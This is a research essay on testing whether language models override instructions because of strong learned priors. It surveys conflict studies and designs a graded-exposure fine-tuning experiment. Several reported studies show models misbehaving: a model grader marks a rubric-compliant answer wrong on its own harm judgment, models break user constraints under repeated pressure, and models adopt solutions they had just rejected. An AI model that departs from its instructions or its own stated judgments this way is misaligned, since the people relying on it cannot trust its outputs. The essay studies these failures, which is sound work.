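Giving the passage priority reduced the difference between known and unknown facts by more than half in both models but didn't eliminate it. The prior still seems to have some influence despite the instruction. However, Verify lets the model reject an unreliable passage, so abstaining after detecting a falsehood complies with the instruction.

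Abstaining was common under Verify, even with true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on those fell from 92% to 63%, and almost all the lost answers were abstentions. Lai and Huang also had prompts that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. Those prompts would make cleaner conflict items if they included enough facts the model already knew.

### When the false answer is absurd

Some false answers in PopQA studies are more believable than others. Jeripity Venkata's program named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. It also named John Farrow, a Hollywood director of the 1940s and 1950s, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008. A model is more likely to spot such errors when it knows the subject well, so how plausible a false answer seems to the model can vary with the subject's popularity.

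To check this, Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 items on which Llama had resisted the false sentence alone, whether or not the answer was absurd. The difference between popularity groups after Llama had answered first then fell from 0.34 to 0.16 on a standard measure of association, but remained significant. This is a harsh test, since it also removed many items that Llama simply knew well. The result suggests that implausibility isn't the whole explanation, but doesn't show how much of the original effect implausibility accounts for.

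*ClashEval* directly varied how plausible the document's answer was. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own. It accepted 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but returned to 20 mg when the document said 3 mg or 300 mg. Across subject areas, models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the original.

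Another of its examples shows that a model can reject an absurd answer without returning to its original one. Asked who had partnered a tennis player at a tournament, GPT-4o originally named Tatiana Poutchek. When the document gave the partner as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", the model answered "Sandy Gumulya", which was correct but wasn't its original answer. It had apparently corrected the silly name. A scorer who counted every departure from the document as reliance on the prior would have mislabeled this response.

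In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of plausibility in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. They used only questions that all five models could reliably answer without a document. Models resisted openly counterfactual passages most often. Plausible errors in psychology misled them most easily, and they flagged those errors least often. Reliable answers don't guarantee equally strong priors, but this selection excludes facts the models didn't know.

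The plausibility of the instructed answer can affect an instruction test in two ways. Before the instruction is given, an implausible answer is less probable relative to the habitual one, a difference that a prior margin captures but page views do not. In a document, an absurd answer is also evidence that the source is unreliable. This second effect should be smaller for an instruction such as "Redefine π as 462", which makes no factual claim. Researchers should still choose instructed answers that are about equally natural at every level of prior strength. Otherwise, the group with the strongest priors may fail more often because its instructed answers are less plausible.

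### The task can reverse the effect

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, showed that a model's response to a passage depends heavily on what the prompt asks it to do with that passage. They first looked for beliefs that each model expressed consistently across several wordings of a question. They then prepared passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to the gravity of Mars and an absurd one to a dance party.

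GPT-5.2 scored lowest when it was supposed to ignore a passage that plausibly contradicted what it knew. When the task was to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89% with an agreeing passage, 72% with an absurd contradiction and 34% with a plausible one.

When the task was to answer only from the passage, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted their priors. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. By contrast, GPT-5.5 and the other models had a perfect record under Jeripity Venkata's document-only instruction. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and had models write an explanation before choosing among four options. They also used questions with more than one defensible answer. Any of these differences might explain why their models failed more often.

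The 31-point drop probably overestimates overrides. A model that misreads an agreeing passage can still answer correctly from memory, so some reading mistakes lower the score only when the passage contradicts what the model remembers. A better control would be a passage about something the model knows nothing about, which requires the same reading but can't be answered from memory.

Conflict made little difference when the models only had to copy out the relevant sentence, which suggests that they could read the contradicting passages. Sun and colleagues also varied the strength of the instructions. Overall scores changed, but the differences between types of passage remained. Because they did not grade the strength of the beliefs, their results show that conflict causes failures under an instruction but don't show whether stronger priors cause more of them.

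Their results also give reason for caution when using a language model to assign override labels. They asked GPT-4o to judge whether answers matched an answer key, even when the key contradicted the facts. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and an answer repeated this advice, as the task required. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect, partly because the advice could be harmful. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

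A judge with the same learned priors as the model under test may make more mistakes on the items where those priors are strongest. The share of responses it labels as overrides could then rise or fall with prior strength even if the model's behavior did not change.

### Newer models

Graded tests are scarce for models released after GPT-5.5. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) comes closest, using 1,244 redefinition items from the Inverse Scaling Prize. GPT-6-astra applied the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so they clearly had a habit to override.

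These rates correspond to about 62 failures for GPT-5.6-terra and only two or three for GPT-6-astra. Dividing the items by prior strength could not reveal a convincing trend in so few failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be a better subject because it followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of items, which leaves about 460 failures to compare.

The paper also reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 44.2% of questions about redefined common words incorrectly, compared with 25.3% of those about invented words. Invented words are a kind of neutral control because they have no ordinary meaning to fall back on. The override account predicts a difference in this direction, while one would expect the opposite if rare words were simply harder. However, the paper is mainly about what happens when a definition is missing from the text the model sees, and an error made without the definition is a wrong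 guess about meaning rather than a failure to obey.

### Which results concern instructions?

The capital-city trends and the main PopQA results concern documents. They show that well-learned facts are harder to displace. A sensible reader would treat a doubtful source the same way. The standard *ClashEval* prompt and Verify fall in between, because they ask the model to use a text without clearly requiring it to accept a falsehood.

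Wang's redefinitions, the strict *ClashEval* prompt, the two PopQA instructions, the context-only task in *Task Matters* and Rana's ban on particular words all state what the model must do. Three of these experiments track actual answers across several levels of prior strength. Rana's ban and the strict *ClashEval* prompt were each tested this way in a single model, and the PopQA instructions in five models but with only 33 or 34 questions at each level. In all three, the priors came from ordinary training, so their strength varied along with every other difference between familiar and unfamiliar material.

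## What happens when experimenters set the prior through training?

An experimenter can separate the strength of a prior from the other features of familiar material by inventing the material and randomly choosing how often a model trains on each piece. Suppose a researcher writes 200 sayings that appear nowhere else, then picks 40 at random that the model will train on 64 times and another 40 that it will train on once. Some sayings will be longer or stranger than others, but each has the same chance of landing in either group. Any remaining imbalance between the groups is due to chance and tends to shrink as the number of sayings grows.

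When researchers randomly assign how many times the model reads each saying in training, they don't have to identify every way the sayings differ. If override labels are more common on sayings the model read 64 times than on those it read less often, by more than chance would explain, the extra exposures caused the increase. If researchers instead compare famous facts with obscure ones, a regression can adjust only for differences that someone has measured.

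Randomly assigning how much extra training each saying gets can show that the training caused more override labels, but not how. The training might have strengthened a habit or made the model worse at understanding the instruction, and either could produce more labels. The reasoning also assumes that the result for each saying depends only on the amount of training on that saying, which isn't always true.

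### Fifty thousand invented people

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small eight-layer language models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a randomly generated name, birth date, birth city, university and major. The researchers wrote several versions of every biography and kept one version, along with the test sentences, out of the training text, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

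During training they gave the models three tests:

- **Recall:** complete a sentence about a person from the training text, with nothing else in the prompt.
- **Reading:** complete a sentence about a person who never appeared in training, after a prompt that contains that person's biography and two others.
- **Conflict:** complete a sentence about a person from the training text, after a biography with altered facts.

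The conflict test therefore used a false document, with no instruction to believe it.

Models trained on documents that stated each fact once learned only to recall facts. They couldn't use a biography in the prompt, so they ignored the false biography in the conflict test. Kim and colleagues then put two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people into every document, in shuffled order. A model had to recall a fact at its first mention but could copy it at the second. These models learned to use facts from the text first and to recall them later. In the conflict test, they consistently followed the false biography, although they could recall the true facts with near certainty.

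Next, the experimenters replaced 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraphs with random alternatives and left the later paragraphs correct. This reversed the outcome. The models still followed the false biography early in training, but later they increasingly gave the fact they had learned. Kim and colleagues suggest that the errors limit how reliable copying can be. If copying is right 99% of the time, recall predicts the next word better once its accuracy exceeds 99%.

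In the earlier experiments, every person appeared equally often. In the last set, frequency was inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth most common person appeared a tenth as often as the first. By my calculation, the most common 5% of people account for about 74% of all appearances under this rule, and an average member of that group appears about 160 times as often as someone in the rarest 5%.

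With 1% errors and skewed frequency, the model came to resist false biographies of the most common 5% of people but followed those of the rarest 5% throughout training. It could sometimes recall a fact about a rare person when the prompt didn't contradict it, but still gave the false one when the prompt did. Because names and facts were random, the common people had no other systematic advantage. This is the cleanest evidence so far that exposure makes a learned answer harder to displace.

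### Strong priors with no gradient

Kim and colleagues grouped facts into ten bins by the probability the model gave the true answer without a biography. Resistance rose with that probability in the model trained on text with 1% errors. This gradient disappeared in the model trained on error-free text, where resistance was low overall, including for facts the model knew very well. The table gives the two models' answers about frequent people.

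| Training text | Gave the learned fact | Gave the false biography's fact |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 19.5% | 69.5% |
| 1% errors | 97.0% | 1.75% |

A weaker prior is unlikely to explain the difference. In the versions where everyone appeared equally often, the models gave the true answer an average probability of 0.998 after error-free training and 0.997 after training with errors. In the equation for the contest between prior and instruction, the errors seem to have changed the weight the prior keeps once the prompt contradicts it, not the size of the prior margin.

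An experiment on the error-free model supports this interpretation. Kim and colleagues switched off the attention heads that contributed most to reading from the prompt. The model then gave the learned fact for frequent people 88% of the time, up from 19.5%, which suggests that it already had the habit of recalling these facts but reading from the prompt had suppressed it.

A flat curve is therefore weak evidence against a set of override labels, even without a floor effect, because the labels may be correct in a model whose failures don't depend much on the strength of its priors.

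Later training can change this too. Kim and colleagues compared two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Olmo-7B, with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further on examples of requests and good responses. The test again used false documents, this time about real capital cities.

| Model | Learned capital, before tuning | Learned capital, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 87% | 18% |
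| Olmo-7B | 55% | 21% |

The models seem unlikely to have forgotten most of the capitals. A base model and its tuned version can probably have similar priors but very different failure rates, so a curve from one shouldn't be used in place of a curve from the other.

In their invented world, the experimenters could control how steeply a model's resistance to false biographies rose with its confidence. They trained the error-free model for 500 more steps on text about 1,000 people that contained errors. Its resistance began to rise with its confidence, and more errors made the slope steeper. Further training on error-free text had the opposite effect on a model originally trained with errors. We don't know whether occasional wrong instructions in training data would similarly lead a model to follow its habits over its instructions, but it seems plausible.

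### When training damages reading

The reading test gives a second warning. It uses people the model has never encountered, so there is no learned fact to compete with the biography. In the terms of the override test these people are neutral controls, and a wrong answer about them can't be an override. Accuracy at the end of training was as follows:

| Errors in the training text | All people equally frequent | Skewed frequency |
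|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When people appeared equally often in the training text and the error rate was 1%, the model first learned to use biographies of people it hadn't seen in training, then lost most of that ability as training continued. Kim and colleagues measured where its attention went when it answered. Early in training, attention concentrated on the relevant fact in the biography. Later it shifted toward the person's name, as if the model were recalling a memorized fact, though it had none for that person. They think the reading mechanism decayed because the model rarely needed it after memorizing everyone in the training text. When some people appeared more often than others, the model kept much of the ability because it still needed to read the biographies of rare people.

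Suppose a researcher compares an early copy of the equal-frequency model with a late one that has stronger priors but is also much worse at reading. The late copy gives more learned answers against the prompt, as a dose-response effect would predict, but its worse reading could account for many of these errors. Neutral controls would reveal the decline in reading if the researcher ran them on every copy instead of assuming that the first copy's score still applied.

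The comparison between frequent and rare people is safer because it is within a single model. A general loss of reading ability affects both groups, so it can't easily create a difference between them, although a loss that affects only the most heavily trained items could.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found what may be such a loss. They wrote 75 invented news items with five questions about each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, so the answer to a question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the news, meaning they trained finished models further on a small amount of new text. Then they asked the questions with and without the relevant item in the prompt.

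As expected, fine-tuning often made the models better at answering without the item in the prompt. But in most runs, accuracy with the item in the prompt fell at some point during training, which Park and colleagues call the "curse of overexposure". This is surprising because the prompt and the training agreed. A stronger habit of giving the learned answer should have helped with or without the item, so an override can't explain the fall.

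The effect didn't appear in every run, and accuracy often recovered with longer training. Park and colleagues suspect that training damaged the models' ability to use information in the prompt, but say that their experiments can't identify the cause. They tested the models on the same news they had trained on, so we also can't tell whether the models had become worse at using prompts in general or only at using those items. This matters for an override experiment because a model's ability to use particular items could get worse as the dose increases. The researcher therefore has to check comprehension on the trained phrases themselves, at every dose.

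### Tripling and equalizing a habit

Experimenters can raise or lower how often an answer appears in training, or strengthen the rival answer instead. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did all three with verbs in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but rarely "donated the library the books". Guo and colleagues changed how often each form appeared with ten verbs in the sentences they used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and used ten other verbs as controls.

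They measured preference using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. The table gives the results in bits per word (one bit is about 0.69 nats), and a higher number means a stronger preference for the usual form.

| Condition | Fine-tuning data | Preference before | Average change over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Usual form three times as frequent | 0.94 | +0.73 |
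| Equalized | Both forms equally frequent | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| Reversed | Unusual form three times as frequent | 0.93 | −0.29 |
| Control verbs | Balanced | 0.96 | +0.03 |

The preference moved in the expected direction each time, and verbs outside the target set hardly changed. The design resembles Hill's suggestion to check whether disease declines after people stop smoking. It also bears on the dispute over whether frequency or consistency builds a prior. The change in preference correlated at 0.84 with the change in the ratio between the two forms, but at only 0.41 with the change in raw frequency.

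The sizes of the changes are harder to explain. Amplifying the usual form had more than twice the effect of amplifying the unusual one. Guo and colleagues interpret this as support for a linguistic theory in which established forms block their rivals. But they acknowledge that GPT-2's original training may be responsible for the difference, because the model already favored the usual form and training in the reversed condition had to overcome that preference.

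The reversed condition also had a smaller effect than the equalized one, which is odd. If a verb takes its usual form in 70 of 100 sentences, tripling the other form gives 70 against 90, which goes past equality, so one would expect the preference to fall at least as far as in the equalized condition. A dose evidently doesn't have a fixed effect when a model has already seen the material, which is a good reason to use invented phrases.

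The experiment shows that changing the training text can raise and lower a prior, but it includes no false document and no instruction telling GPT-2 to use the less familiar form.

### A habit that develops before its exceptions

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) built a much simpler conflict. Each training example is a row of three symbols. Usually all three differ, and the correct output is the third. But when the third symbol repeats the first, the correct output is the second. A model that has learned only to copy the third symbol will get every exception wrong.

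Examples of copying made up 90%, 95% or 98% of the training data. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance at some point during training. So training on a common habit and a rare exception is enough to make a model systematically follow the habit when it should make the exception.

The runs can't show whether a larger share of copying examples makes those errors more common, because Dahiya and Blondin varied that share along with the number of symbols, the size of the model, the learning rate and the length of training. The task also has no instruction that could be overridden. The row of symbols determines the right answer, and a model that hasn't yet learned the exception lacks the skill to give it.

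In another experiment, they varied the share of training text that contained the exception and kept everything else fixed. They trained models on Wikipedia text and replaced up to 30% of it with sentences that mention two people, repeat one of the names and then require the other. For example, Mary and John visit a store, and John hands a drink to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", but models early in training tend to favor the repeated name. The table gives the final accuracy in choosing between the two names.

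| Share of these sentences in training | Names from the training sentences | New names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% |
| 15% | 100% | 91% |
| 30% | 100% | 76% |

More practice did not always produce a more general skill. At 30%, the model was perfect on familiar names but worse on new ones than the models with less practice. An experimenter who mixes instruction-following examples into the training data to keep comprehension high should therefore test comprehension with wording the model hasn't practiced.

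In all three runs of both the 5% and 15% conditions, accuracy on new names fell below one half early in training and then recovered. A researcher who stopped training at the low point would therefore report a strong habit that would have almost disappeared with more training. Copies of a model that receive different doses should train for the same number of steps, and testing them at several points would reveal a temporary effect.

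### Was Memory Dial ever tested against instructions?

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, found a way to adjust memorization without changing the number of exposures. Their method trains a model on a mixture of two losses, where a loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the model's scores by a temperature of 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which makes every difference between the answers' scores ten times as large. The adjustable parameter, α, ranges from 0 to 1.

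The experimenters inserted 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data and held back the rest. Accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-back questions barely changed. One of their examples is very close to a Memo Trap item. Given "We are all in the gutter, but", GPT-2 produced a vague continuation at α = 0 and the rest of Oscar Wilde's line, "some of us are looking at the stars", at α = 1.

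Zhang and Emami's main experiments don't include the obvious next test, which is telling the model to end the line differently. They measured recall, accuracy on unseen questions and the variety of the model's outputs. Stable accuracy on unseen questions is reassuring, but a model could maintain it while getting worse at following an instruction about a memorized line.

Using the dial to measure dose would also need some care. If the correct one of two tokens already leads by 1 nat, the sharpened loss scales the lead to 10 nats and gives almost no further push. If it trails by 1 nat, the push is about 14 times that of the ordinary loss. The sharpened loss is therefore effective at moving the correct token into first place but does little to extend its lead. Zhang and Emami instead attribute their results to a process that reinforces predictions the model is already confident about, an explanation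 that is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

Memorized text became more probable overall as α rose, so the margins may well have grown. But a researcher who wants a graded prior should measure the margin at each setting and not assume that the prior is twice as strong at α = 0.8 as at α = 0.4. Because α applies to the whole model, a single run also can't use different settings for different phrases.

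### Doses can affect one another

The closest precedent for a graded exposure experiment comes from privacy research. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned models on records containing invented secrets, such as a four-digit code belonging to a particular email sender. Each code appeared between 2 and 64 times, and the codes replaced ordinary examples so that the total amount of training stayed the same. They then checked how highly the model ranked the true code among all 10,000 possibilities.

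More appearances led to better recall. In Qwen3-1.7B, a code that appeared 8 times typically ranked about 625th, while one that appeared 16 times typically ranked first. But three other choices had effects as large as the dose:

| Comparison at a fixed dose | Model | Typical rank of the true code |
|---|---|---|
| 8 appearances, early or late in training | Qwen3-1.7B | 1,040th or 90th |
| 4 appearances, with all codes at that dose or with other codes at other doses | GPT-OSS-20B | 970th or 1st |
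| 8 appearances, early or late, with a shrinking learning rate | GPT-OSS-20B | 23rd or 4,000th |

I converted these ranks from the median scores that Schwarzschild and colleagues report. Late appearances left a stronger memory when the learning rate (the size of the adjustment a model makes at each step) stayed constant, but had almost no effect when it shrank over the course of training, as it often does in practice.

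Comparing single and mixed doses suggests that how well a model learns an item depends on more than that item's own dose. A code that appeared four times seemed almost unlearned in a single-dose run, but became easy to recall when the run also included codes that appeared more often. Perhaps the frequent codes taught the model to associate senders with codes in general, which made the rarer ones easier to learn. Whatever the reason, an experimenter who mixes doses can't assume that four exposures would have the same effect on their own.

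An exposure also builds a habit only if the model has to produce the answer without seeing it. When the code was visible in the prompt during training, GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy it, and even after 64 appearances, the true code typically ranked below 4,000th. Park and colleagues similarly found that models learned almost nothing from training questions about a news item when the item appeared earlier in the conversation.

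### An experiment with a contrary instruction

None of these six studies combined graded exposures with an instruction to give a different answer. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing a conflict but used false documents. Schwarzschild and colleagues controlled exposure best but tested recall. An experiment that combines graded exposures with a conflicting instruction would not be especially difficult, and the earlier results suggest how to design it.

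The researcher begins with 200 invented sayings, each with two possible endings. For example, "A patient miller counts the" could end with "ladders" or "candles". The model should assign the two endings about equal probability before the experiment. A coin toss decides which ending it will learn, so that habitual answers are not, on average, more natural than instructed ones.

The researcher then divides the sayings at random into five sets of 40 and fine-tunes five copies of the model. The table shows the number of exposures.

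| Set | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 16 | 64 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 64 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Each saying gets every dose in one of the copies, so an unusually awkward saying contributes equally to all five points on the curve. The researcher can also compare the same saying across doses to test directly whether strengthening its prior changes the answer. The nonzero doses increase by factors of four, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

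Each copy trains on 40 × (0 + 1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 3,400 examples containing the sayings, plus 6,600 ordinary instruction-following examples that are the same for every copy, for a total of 10,000. The researcher repeats the procedure with at least three random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other chance features of training. Three seeds produce 15 fine-tuned models, and more seeds would give a better idea of how much the results vary from run to run.

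The sayings should appear in varied contexts, so that the model doesn't learn to produce the ending only after one particular sentence. A saying's ending must not appear earlier in the same training example. The learning rate should stay constant, and exposures should be spread evenly through training, with sayings that appear only once placed at random positions.

After training, every copy completes every saying under three conditions:

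1. With no instruction, which gives the prior margin.
2. With an instruction to end on the other word, which creates a conflict item.
3. With an instruction to end on the learned word, which tests the reversal.

The researcher separately checks comprehension of the instructions at each dose, and records the margins as well as the answers in case the instruction is so effective that no dose produces an override. Whoever assigns the override labels shouldn't know which dose a saying received.

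If the labels track overrides, they should become more common as the dose rises in the second condition, while comprehension stays high and steady. Failures in the third condition should become rarer. Other results would also be informative:

- **Many errors at zero exposures.** The model has no learned ending for these sayings, so fine-tuning has probably damaged instruction following in general, or the task was too hard from the start.
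- **Lower comprehension on the most heavily trained sayings.** The curse of overexposure may have reached those items, and the rise in labels could come from misreading.
- **A larger prior margin with no change under the contrary instruction.** The model has learned the habit but doesn't let it compete, like the model that Kim and colleagues trained on error-free text. The labels remain untested.

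Rotating the doses makes the mixture the same in every copy, so no set of sayings has an unfair advantage. The doses still interfere with each other, though, so the resulting curve depends on that mixture. A few extra copies in which all the trained sayings have four exposures would show how much the heavily repeated ones had changed the result. The researcher should also run a pilot, because the codes in Qwen3-1.7B reached the top rank after 16 appearances. If the sayings are as easy to learn as the codes, smaller steps between 1 and 16 would be more useful than a dose of 64.

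Habits learned in a few hours of fine-tuning may differ from those learned over trillions of tokens of pretraining. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" appears in novels, greeting cards and arguments about whether it is true, and the model learned it alongside everything else. A researcher could approximate this by inserting the invented sayings into the pretraining text of a small open model, at the same five doses, and then instruction-tuning it as usual. This would require far more computation, and instruction tuning could weaken the habits as sharply as it did for Pythia's capitals, so it makes sense to try fine-tuning first.

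## How can a test show that comprehension stayed constant?

The test requires comprehension to stay constant as the prior gets stronger, but researchers can only infer comprehension from a second task. Different tasks can lead to different conclusions, and some test little more than copying.

### Four checks on one prompt

Take the Memo Trap item that should end in "heavy" instead of "fonder". A researcher could check comprehension of its instruction in four ways:

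| Check | Example | How a model could pass without understanding | How a model could fail despite understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the instruction | "Which word must the quote end in?" | It copies "heavy" from the prompt | It reaches its output limit before finishing |
| Judge a supplied answer | "Does 'Absence makes the heart grow fonder' obey the instruction?" | It says "no" to every answer | It judges whether the quote is genuine instead |
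| Carry it out on a neutral control | End "Gardening makes the neighbors grow" in "heavy" | It happens to prefer "heavy" | It lacks the skill the instruction requires |
| Choose the compliant answer from a list | "fonder", "heavy", "stronger" or "fainter" | It matches a listed word to one in the instruction | Its learned prior pulls it toward "fonder" |

Choosing from a list is the hardest check to interpret because it nearly repeats the conflict item. A model that picks "fonder" may have misread the instruction, or it may have understood it and overridden it again. If overrides affect the check in this way, comprehension will seem to fall as the prior gets stronger, and the researcher may discard correct labels.

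The neutral control leaves out the famous quote, so it can't detect a misreading that the quote causes. Asking the model to judge a supplied answer is a better check for that problem, because the quote stays in the prompt but the model doesn't have to complete it. The researcher should supply equal numbers of compliant and noncompliant answers, so that a model that rejects everything scores 50%. If every supplied answer were noncompliant, that model would score 100%.

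Whichever check a researcher uses, the instruction should have the same wording as in the conflict item. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for answers of an exact length. The models complied 55% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 37% of the time with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". A model can respond quite differently to instructions that people agree mean the same thing. A neutral control with a reworded instruction could therefore make comprehension look better or worse than it is on the conflict items.

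### Why restating an instruction proves little

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with firm constraints, then pushed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or add another component. After each of the first five turns, he asked the model to restate the constraints in a copy of the conversation, so its reply couldn't affect the original. In all 1,423 runs where the last restatement was complete, the model reproduced the constraints with at least 80% accuracy.

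The proposals often stretched or broke at least one of those constraints even when the model had restated them correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs where this happened ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42% to 99%. Opus classed most of these cases as stretches rather than clear violations. Human raters found outright violations in 37% of the runs with repeated pressure, compared with 8% of single-turn runs.

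The brief stayed in the conversation throughout, so a model could pass the restatement test by copying it. As Kruthof points out, the restatements show that a model could still find and reproduce the constraints, which rules out one explanation for the failures. They don't show that the model knew what would violate those constraints. Also, the conflict was between a user's original instructions and later requests, so these failures aren't evidence of a learned prior's influence.

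A model can also fail the restatement check for reasons unrelated to comprehension. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% at first, but most of its final restatements had hit an output limit. When Kruthof repeated them with a higher limit, the model scored 100%.

Even a correct explanation in a model's own words may be weak evidence of comprehension. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but when they did, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

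We usually take a good definition as evidence that a person understands a concept, because people who can define a rhyme scheme can normally recognize and use one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference fails if models misunderstand things in ways that people don't. Their study concerns concepts learned in training, but the same problem applies to an instruction in a prompt, which is easier to copy.

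A model that states an instruction correctly can also fail to follow it because it lacks the skill. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems with a total of at least 300 words. In its reasoning, the model set a target of 150 words for each, but the finished poems were too short. It had evidently understood the requirement, but small models are poor at controlling length, which is enough to explain the result without a habit of writing short poems.

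### Can a model reject an answer and still use it?

Kawada and Kellis, whose equation describes how models weigh suggestions against priors, also studied whether models act on their own judgments. They gave twelve models logic puzzles made of clauses such as "x1 or x3 or not x6". Solving a puzzle means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. In one task, each model had to judge a proposed solution that broke at least one clause. In another, it had to solve the puzzle after a user or a software tool supplied the same faulty solution.

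When they could write out their working, eleven models rejected at least 90% of the faulty solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. But when solving the puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 faulty solutions and then adopted every one.

This is a strong reason to measure comprehension separately from use. Qwen3-32B would appear unable to recognize a broken clause if a researcher saw only its final answers, and safe from faulty suggestions if the researcher saw only its judgments. Tests of override labels need both measurements for the same reason.

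But the finding concerns supplied answers, so it doesn't measure instruction overrides. The faulty solution came from the prompt rather than from a habit. When a tool supplied it, the prompt had told the model to use that tool, so adopting the solution was partly obedient.

Another difference between the two tasks is that the model could reason before giving a verdict in the judging task but had to give only a bare answer when solving the puzzles. When Kawada and Kellis required bare verdicts in the judging task too, Llama-3.1-70B's rejection rate fell from 97% to 0.2%, so it may not have detected the broken clauses while solving the puzzles. Gemma-4-E4B still rejected 97% without written reasoning, but that isn't clear evidence of understanding, because for ten of the twelve models, such one-word verdicts were no better than chance once valid solutions were included.

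Later tests in physics and biology let the models show their working in both tasks. In most cases where the models could judge answers reasonably well, they still adopted more than 80% of the wrong answers they had rejected. Most models wrote very little before answering, despite having room for thousands of tokens. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. On circuit and gene-sequence problems, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it couldn't show its working, 45% when its working was short and 21% when it was long. A comprehension check should therefore allow the same amount of reasoning as the conflict item.

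The comprehension check should also come before the answer or in a separate conversation. In an arithmetic experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged a supplied value correct on 58 of 60 items before it answered. After answering, it judged the value correct on 29 items, close to the 28 on which it had used the value. When Kawada and Kellis altered the model's internal activity so that it never used the value, it called all 60 values incorrect. If a researcher asks "Did you understand the instruction?" after a wrong answer, the model's reply may reflect the answer it gave rather than what it understood.

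### When the prior changes how a model reads the instruction

A strong prior can also change how a model reads the prompt. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered mathematics problems and puzzles. In one, the rabbits in the familiar breeding puzzle are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence. In another, the prompt includes a note that the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving disks. The model treated the "not" as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

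Most of these conflicts come from the content of the question, as in the altered riddles, though the Tower of Hanoi example is close to a direct instruction. Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models go wrong:

- **Interpretation Overload:** the model considers several readings of a plain condition and drifts away from the straightforward one.
- **Input Distrust:** the model assumes that the condition contains a typing or translation error.
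- **Partial Instruction Attention:** the model attends to only some of the conditions, often the later or more noticeable ones.

These responses differ in how much evidence of comprehension they provide. A model that calls "not" a typing error must have registered the word and what it would mean, but one that never mentions the condition may not have registered it at all.

To separate misreading from habit, Jang and colleagues had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether it had taken in the conditions. They then calculated accuracy among the responses that passed. Here are some of the results for the puzzles:

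| Model | Responses judged to have taken in the conditions | Accuracy, all responses | Accuracy, only those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no extended reasoning | 84% | 68% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 96% | 37% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 59% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 30% | 56% |

Extended reasoning made Qwen3-32B more likely to notice the conditions but much less likely to answer correctly, so a failure to notice them can't explain the drop in accuracy. Misinterpretation could still explain it, because the judge passed a response if the conditions appeared in even part of the reasoning, and the model could reinterpret them later.

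### The case of redefined operators

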